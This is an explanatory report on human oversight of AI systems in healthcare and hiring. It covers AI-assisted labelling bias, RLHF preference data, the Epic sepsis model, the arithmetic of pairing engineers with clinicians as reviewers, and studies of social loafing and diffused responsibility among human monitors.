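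GPT-4's answers scored 0.47 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, when compared with labels people had made unaided. The same answers scored 0.79 when compared with labels people had made with GPT-4's help. Its suggestions also changed how common a theme seemed to be in the data. "Basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts in the unaided labels and 19 in the assisted ones.

The workers weren't specialists, and many of the labels were a matter of opinion. Suggestions seem to help more when there is a definite answer. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 17 research staff looked for side effects in clinical notes both with and without AI, in random order. The AI cut their median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds and made their labels more accurate.

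In a study by Kim and colleagues, two ophthalmologists saved no time with AI suggestions, but they confirmed more lesions. Nearly all of the additional lesions were microaneurysms. The researchers interpret this as better detection, and they may well be right, but the number of confirmed lesions doesn't show whether the additional ones were real lesions that the doctors would have missed or specks that they would have rightly ignored.

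In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people let more of the AI's mistakes through when they had the extra work of correcting each one they flagged.

One remedy is to hide the AI's labels until people have recorded their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. In *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, two experts outlined structures on unmarked scans, without seeing the AI's version or each other's, to provide an independent standard for testing the AI. Labeling unmarked scans takes longer, so a developer might reasonably use AI suggestions for the training labels and have people label the test data without them.

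### Turning preferences into a reward

Language models also learn from people's judgments of whole answers, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues with the method's two-stage form. First, people choose the better answer in each pair, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Then the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

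The standard formula for the first stage gives each answer a reward r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is one point higher, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. If people split 60 to 40, the reward gap is about 0.4 points. The labellers never see most of the finished model's answers, so they influence those answers only through the reward.

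*ProMedical* (2026) points out that a labeller's comparison of answers doesn't show how much better the chosen one was, or whether the labeller was trading safety against helpfulness.

Who makes the comparisons also matters. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians judged each of about 7,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so on average two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians agreed with the users who had originally compared the answers only 60% to 64% of the time. A medical chatbot trained on its users' preferences would therefore learn somewhat different things from one trained on physicians'.

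### Consultation and the power to change something

Patients, job applicants and defendants seldom make any of the five decisions. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that developers should work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect, because they know the history and can advise on hard ethical questions. Their example is the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people affected by bail decisions to speak at academic conferences. This led to closer collaboration and a tutorial on pre-trial detention, but Kusner and Loftus don't report that it changed any bail algorithm.

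The people involved are a check on the system if their objection forces the developer to change the target, collect more data or postpone the release until it has dealt with the objection. They have only been consulted if the developer can carry on regardless, as with Ofqual's advisory group, which had no power over how the regulator applied its grading algorithm.

Consultation can still provide information that developers lack. Black patients could have described how hard it was to get care, which might have led someone to question cost as a measure of need. But someone with authority has to act on what patients say. Obermeyer and colleagues had no authority over the manufacturer either. It chose to repeat their analysis and work on a new target, and they acknowledge that other companies might not do the same.

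### How far an early correction reaches

The main argument for early oversight is that one correction can affect every later decision. In the health-care case, doctors' reviews barely changed who entered the programme, whereas selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have made the group 29.2% Black instead of 19.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because nobody had told them about the bias and administrative rules also affected enrolment. Still, each doctor could correct only one patient's case at a time. An early mistake can also affect every later decision, as the choice to predict cost did.

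An early correction may also not reach every user. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its improved sepsis model, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Even a well-designed system can meet conditions that its developers didn't test. For example, testing a model at one hospital doesn't show how quickly another hospital's laboratory works. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the model could not have warned about them in time. At Emory, the figure was about 10%.

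The system can also change the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and lab cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

Gatzioura recommended testing hiring systems before launch because it is hard to predict how they will develop in use or to correct them afterwards, but she also wanted employers to keep monitoring them. Wong and colleagues similarly advise each hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients. Ideally, they would have first run both versions without alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

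## Pairing technical and domain experts, and other shared checks

When a hospital tests a model on its own patients, the argument for using both an engineer and a radiologist is that people with different training miss different problems. The engineer can check whether the data arrive intact and whether accuracy holds up across scanners and groups of patients, while the radiologist can spot outputs that make no medical sense.

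Gaube and colleagues give a detailed version of the example, in which the head-scan tool can go wrong in both ways. Some images may never reach the server that runs the AI. A radiologist might take the missing flag for a clean result, but an engineer who compares the number of scans taken with the number analysed would find that some were missing. The tool may also perform badly on patients who have had brain surgery. If it raises a false alarm on such a scan, an engineer would see a valid probability in the right format, while a radiologist would recognise the surgical scar.

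### The arithmetic of a mixed pair

To illustrate how much pairing an engineer with a clinician could help, suppose half of a system's faults are technical and half are clinical, and each expert finds 80% of the faults in their own field and 20% of those in the other. An engineer working alone would miss 20% of the technical faults and 80% of the clinical ones, or half of all faults.

A pair of reviewers misses a fault only if both of them miss it. If their misses are unrelated, the chance of this is one person's miss rate multiplied by the other's. For example, if an engineer misses 80% of clinical faults and a clinician misses 20%, two engineers together miss 64% (0.8 × 0.8), while an engineer and a clinician together miss 16% (0.8 × 0.2).

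| Who checks | Technical faults missed | Clinical faults missed | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Two engineers | 4% | 64% | 34% |
| Two generalists, who each find half of both kinds | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One engineer and one clinician | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Adding a second engineer cuts the share of missed faults by 16 percentage points, and adding a clinician instead cuts it by 34. Each generalist finds half of all faults, as each specialist does, but a pair of generalists does worse than an engineer and a clinician because the generalists have no particular strengths to combine.

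Two engineers are still the better choice for technical faults. With these hit rates, they would find more faults overall if more than 80% of the faults were technical. A half-finished program that keeps crashing may well meet that threshold, but a tool about to go onto a ward probably doesn't.

### Faults that neither expert sees

The table's figures depend on every fault being visible to somebody. Suppose instead that a fifth of all faults are hidden from both kinds of expert, and that the same hit rates apply to the rest. The mixed pair then misses 20% + 0.8 × 16%, or about 33% of all faults, and two engineers miss about 47%. The mixed pair misses about twice as many faults as in the table, and its lead over the two engineers shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 14.

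Both experts might, for example, accept the training labels as correct. If specialists have labelled dust on a camera lens as tiny bulges in a blood vessel, an engineer will find that the model reproduces the labels accurately, and a clinician may make the same mistake as the labellers. Adding a second clinician wouldn't necessarily catch it.

People outside both professions can see some of these faults. At the seminar that led to Gaube and colleagues' framework, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued that formal audits by experts often miss harms that users discover, particularly harms to marginalised communities (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of Human Oversight*).

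Other faults show up only when people combine two kinds of knowledge. The team that exposed the bias in the US algorithm using cost to measure medical need included a physician, Ziad Obermeyer, and an economist, Sendhil Mullainathan. The team had to ask a clinical question, whether cost really measures illness, and compare many patients statistically. They then worked with the manufacturer on a new target for the algorithm to predict.

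In this well-documented case, people with medical and technical knowledge validated a system together, but only after the algorithm was in wide use. One success can't show how often a team with a single kind of expertise would have found the same fault. The case does show a limit of the multiplication, under which this fault would count as missed if the doctor and the economist had worked separately and only pooled their lists. A pair therefore needs time to discuss the system as well as to examine it alone.

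### Who recommends mixed teams, and why

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for planning and documenting oversight. Users first describe the job, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation. For each layer of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance), they then describe the overseers' goals, tools, skills and authority. Finally, they set out how the overseers will monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

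Small groups of the paper's authors filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head scans. They concluded that detailed answers require people who know the job, people who know the technology, and people who know AI governance and ethics.

The hiring example shows why it helps to pair technical and domain experts. Applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and an AI trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound leads to mistakes in the transcript, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these can lower the score. A hiring manager who watches the video can tell that the transcript has turned a good answer into nonsense, but might assume it's a one-off. The aggregate figures can show a technician whether scores have shifted for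 a whole group, though the technician might take lower scores for a real difference between applicants.

Under the air traffic control template, safety engineers work between the two professions, investigating the problems controllers report and translating them into technical specifications. In insulin delivery, the person with the relevant practical knowledge is often the patient, who can compare the device's reading with symptoms such as shaking or sweating.

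These examples show that people can use the template in very different fields and that it helps them notice gaps. But the groups wrote them as illustrations and did not observe overseers at work, so the examples don't show whether the resulting oversight catches more errors.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader recommendation for healthcare, which is to involve people from different disciplines throughout an AI system's life, including health professionals, patient representatives, ethicists, data managers and lawyers. This is one of 30 practices for trustworthy AI agreed by 117 experts from 50 countries. The experts "highly recommended" it for research prototypes as well as for tools intended for patients. They gave mechanisms for human oversight the same rating only for tools intended for patients.

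The experts reached agreement through a modified Delphi process, in which a panel repeatedly comments and votes on a list. This took eight rounds over two years. Groups of three, drawn from clinicians, data scientists and computer engineers, wrote the first proposals. In the final vote, fewer than 5% of the experts disagreed with any recommendation.

That is strong evidence of what experts believe, but people who join an interdisciplinary consortium probably already favour interdisciplinary work. The consortium also discarded proposals for specific methods, which had attracted much of the criticism in an early survey. The guideline is therefore clearer about whom to involve than about what they should do when they disagree.

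In the 2023 preprint, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues give practical examples, such as regular group meetings and a one-day workshop with 15 people from several disciplines. They suggest that clinicians, technicians, data managers and equipment suppliers help list the ways data might vary between hospitals. Such a workshop could uncover many risks before anyone builds the system, but the finished product still needs to be examined because nobody at the workshop has seen its output.

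Neither Gaube and colleagues' framework nor *FUTURE-AI* is based on a comparison between mixed teams and teams from a single discipline. Researchers could run such a comparison by planting 40 realistic faults in a system, half technical and half clinical, and asking 20 engineers and 20 clinicians to each examine it alone. They could then combine the lists of faults found by any two people, which would give 190 pairs of engineers and 400 mixed pairs. Because the same people would appear in many pairs, the results would carry less information than those from the same number of independent pairs, but they would show whether the two professions miss different faults. Other participants would have to work in actual pairs, because people may behave differently when they know that someone else is also checking.

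### When two checkers each do less

They often do behave differently. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people make less effort on a shared task than they would alone.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated process. To fully check one of the automation's 144 diagnoses, they had to open two pieces of raw data. Some were solely responsible for this monitoring. Others were told that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same process and that only the team's result would count. The automation never failed during the 48 minutes, though participants believed it might.

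| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| Each member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| The pair together | 125 | 19 |

Each person in a pair checked about a quarter fewer diagnoses than a person working alone. Together, a pair checked 13 more diagnoses than a person working alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person.

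The averages are somewhat more favorable to pairs than that conclusion suggests. If the difference is real, adding a partner cut the number of unchecked diagnoses from 32 to 19. Two people who each worked as hard as those on their own, and chose independently what to check, would have left about 7 unchecked. On these figures, loafing eliminated roughly half of the expected gain, though the study is too small to tell whether it eliminated half or all of it.

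Pairs did better than individuals for about the first eight minutes, but their lead then almost disappeared. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people in pairs checked slightly less. The session lasted 48 minutes, much less than a real shift.

Dietlind Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), reports two experiments that also measured how many failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. Pairs who instead expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and did better as a team.

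A loss of this size would seriously weaken the mixed pair in the earlier example. If both experts' hit rates fell by a quarter, to 60% for their own kind of fault and 15% for the other, the pair would miss 0.4 × 0.85 = 34% of faults, the same share as two engineers working at full effort. The mixed pair would still do better than a single engineer, who misses half.

Research on automated cockpits also gives little support to the idea that a second person is enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook a problem the automation had failed to report, and to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to overlook problems. According to Cymek and colleagues, a 2001 follow-up by Mosier and others,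 *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, also found no obvious advantage for teams.

Loafing may not be the only reason. Two people who watch the same instruments can both miss a failure that raises no alarm, however hard they try. Their misses are then correlated, so multiplying their individual miss rates underestimates how often both will miss a failure.

Larger groups may do worse still. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which assumes that each additional checker makes individuals about 15% less reliable. On that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The calculation is a useful warning to organisations that respond to each failure by adding another checker.

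### Responsibility that falls between two people

People can also neglect a check because they think it belongs to someone else. When Gaube and colleagues' group documented the roles and decision thresholds in the hiring case, it found that responsibility might be spread between two officially appointed overseers, and took this as a reason to define the overseers' roles more clearly.

The paper does not identify the two overseers, but the published example shows how the problem could arise. The hiring manager can ignore the AI's score for one applicant. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the AI altogether or warn the others. All three decide for themselves whether to act. Suppose the technician notices that scores for non-native speakers are falling and sends a warning. The AI may keep scoring applicants while the compliance officer waits for the technician to establish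 the cause and the technician waits for the compliance officer to decide whether the fall is unfair.

Two other examples raise the same risk. The air traffic control group listed unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors, and the head-scan group listed diffusion of responsibility among the people who look for patterns across cases. That three of the four examples mention this risk suggests that naming more overseers can create a problem as well as solve one, though it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

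### What a pair needs in order to work

The experiments tested people who had the same job and the same information. One diligent person could have checked everything, so each member of a pair could reasonably expect the other to catch anything they missed. Cymek and colleagues cite the psychologists Karau and Williams, who think people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to matter. In a mixed pair, an engineer can't rely on a radiologist to check the data pipeline, or a radiologist on an engineer to check for surgical scars. If Karau and Williams are right, giving people distinct tasks should reduce loafing, though these experiments didn't test that.

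The technical and domain experts' tasks have to be clearly divided in writing. Some decisions belong to both professions, such as the probability at which the head-scan tool raises an alarm. This threshold is a software setting, but it determines how many bleeds the hospital misses and how many false alarms its doctors have to review. A named person should be responsible for it. Uber clearly divided tasks between two operators in its early test cars, but later gave both jobs to one operator.

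Individual feedback is harder to arrange for a real system than it was in the laboratory, because nobody has a complete list of the system's faults. Planting errors could provide a partial list. The person running the validation could slip a batch of corrupted images into the engineer's test data and a few plausible but wrong findings into the radiologist's sample, then tell each of them what they missed.

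Each expert should also record a judgment before seeing the other's. Suppose the engineer circulates a list of faults first, and the clinician becomes half as likely to notice any fault that isn't on it. The pair then misses 48% of the clinical faults and 18% of the technical ones, or 33% overall, compared with 16% if they had judged independently. The AI Act's rule that two people must "separately" verify a biometric match seems to have a similar purpose. After recording their judgments, the experts can compare them and look for faults that take both kinds of knowledge to see.

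The two experts will often disagree, because they are paired to catch faults the other doesn't see. Requiring both to agree before a fault counts would defeat that purpose. With the same hit rates, both would independently find only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the faults, so the pair would miss 84%, far more than one engineer alone. A majority vote in a larger group has the same weakness, since a single radiologist among five engineers would lose every vote about surgical scars. Lekadir and colleagues suggest such a vote for choosing which clinical problems a tool should address, and it may suit that purpose.

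It is better to let either expert's objection trigger an investigation, although this produces more false alarms. If each expert wrongly objects to 10% of the sound parts of a system, the pair will object to 19% of them. But a false alarm before release usually leads to some extra testing and doesn't harm a patient, so the pair can be more suspicious than a doctor reviewing live cases.

Evidence can settle many of these objections. If the radiologist suspects that the tool confuses scars with bleeds, the engineer can collect 200 scans from patients who have had surgery and count the false alarms. Other disagreements are about values, such as how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra bleed found. Tests can't resolve those, so the organisation has to decide in advance who will make the final decision.

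Finally, someone has to act on what the pair finds. Suppose the mixed pair finds 84% of the faults, but managers worried about the launch date fix only half of those. That leaves 58% of the faults in the system. A single engineer who finds half the faults and can hold up the release until someone fixes them leaves 50%.

The template's examples give overseers different amounts of this power. For head scans, the senior radiologists, safety staff and designers who look for patterns can suspend the tool or require retraining. In insulin delivery, clinicians can change a patient's settings, but only the manufacturer can change the software. In air traffic control, a new version often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it, so holding back a release doesn't depend on one person's willingness to object.

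Outside evaluators might find it easier to reject a system than a developer's own staff would, but the *FUTURE-AI* consortium decided against recommending that third parties carry out clinical evaluations. It considered this impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. People whose employer wants to sell the product will therefore still do much of the testing. A hospital's own engineer and radiologist can refuse to switch the system on if the hospital gives them that authority, though they can't make the vendor fix it.
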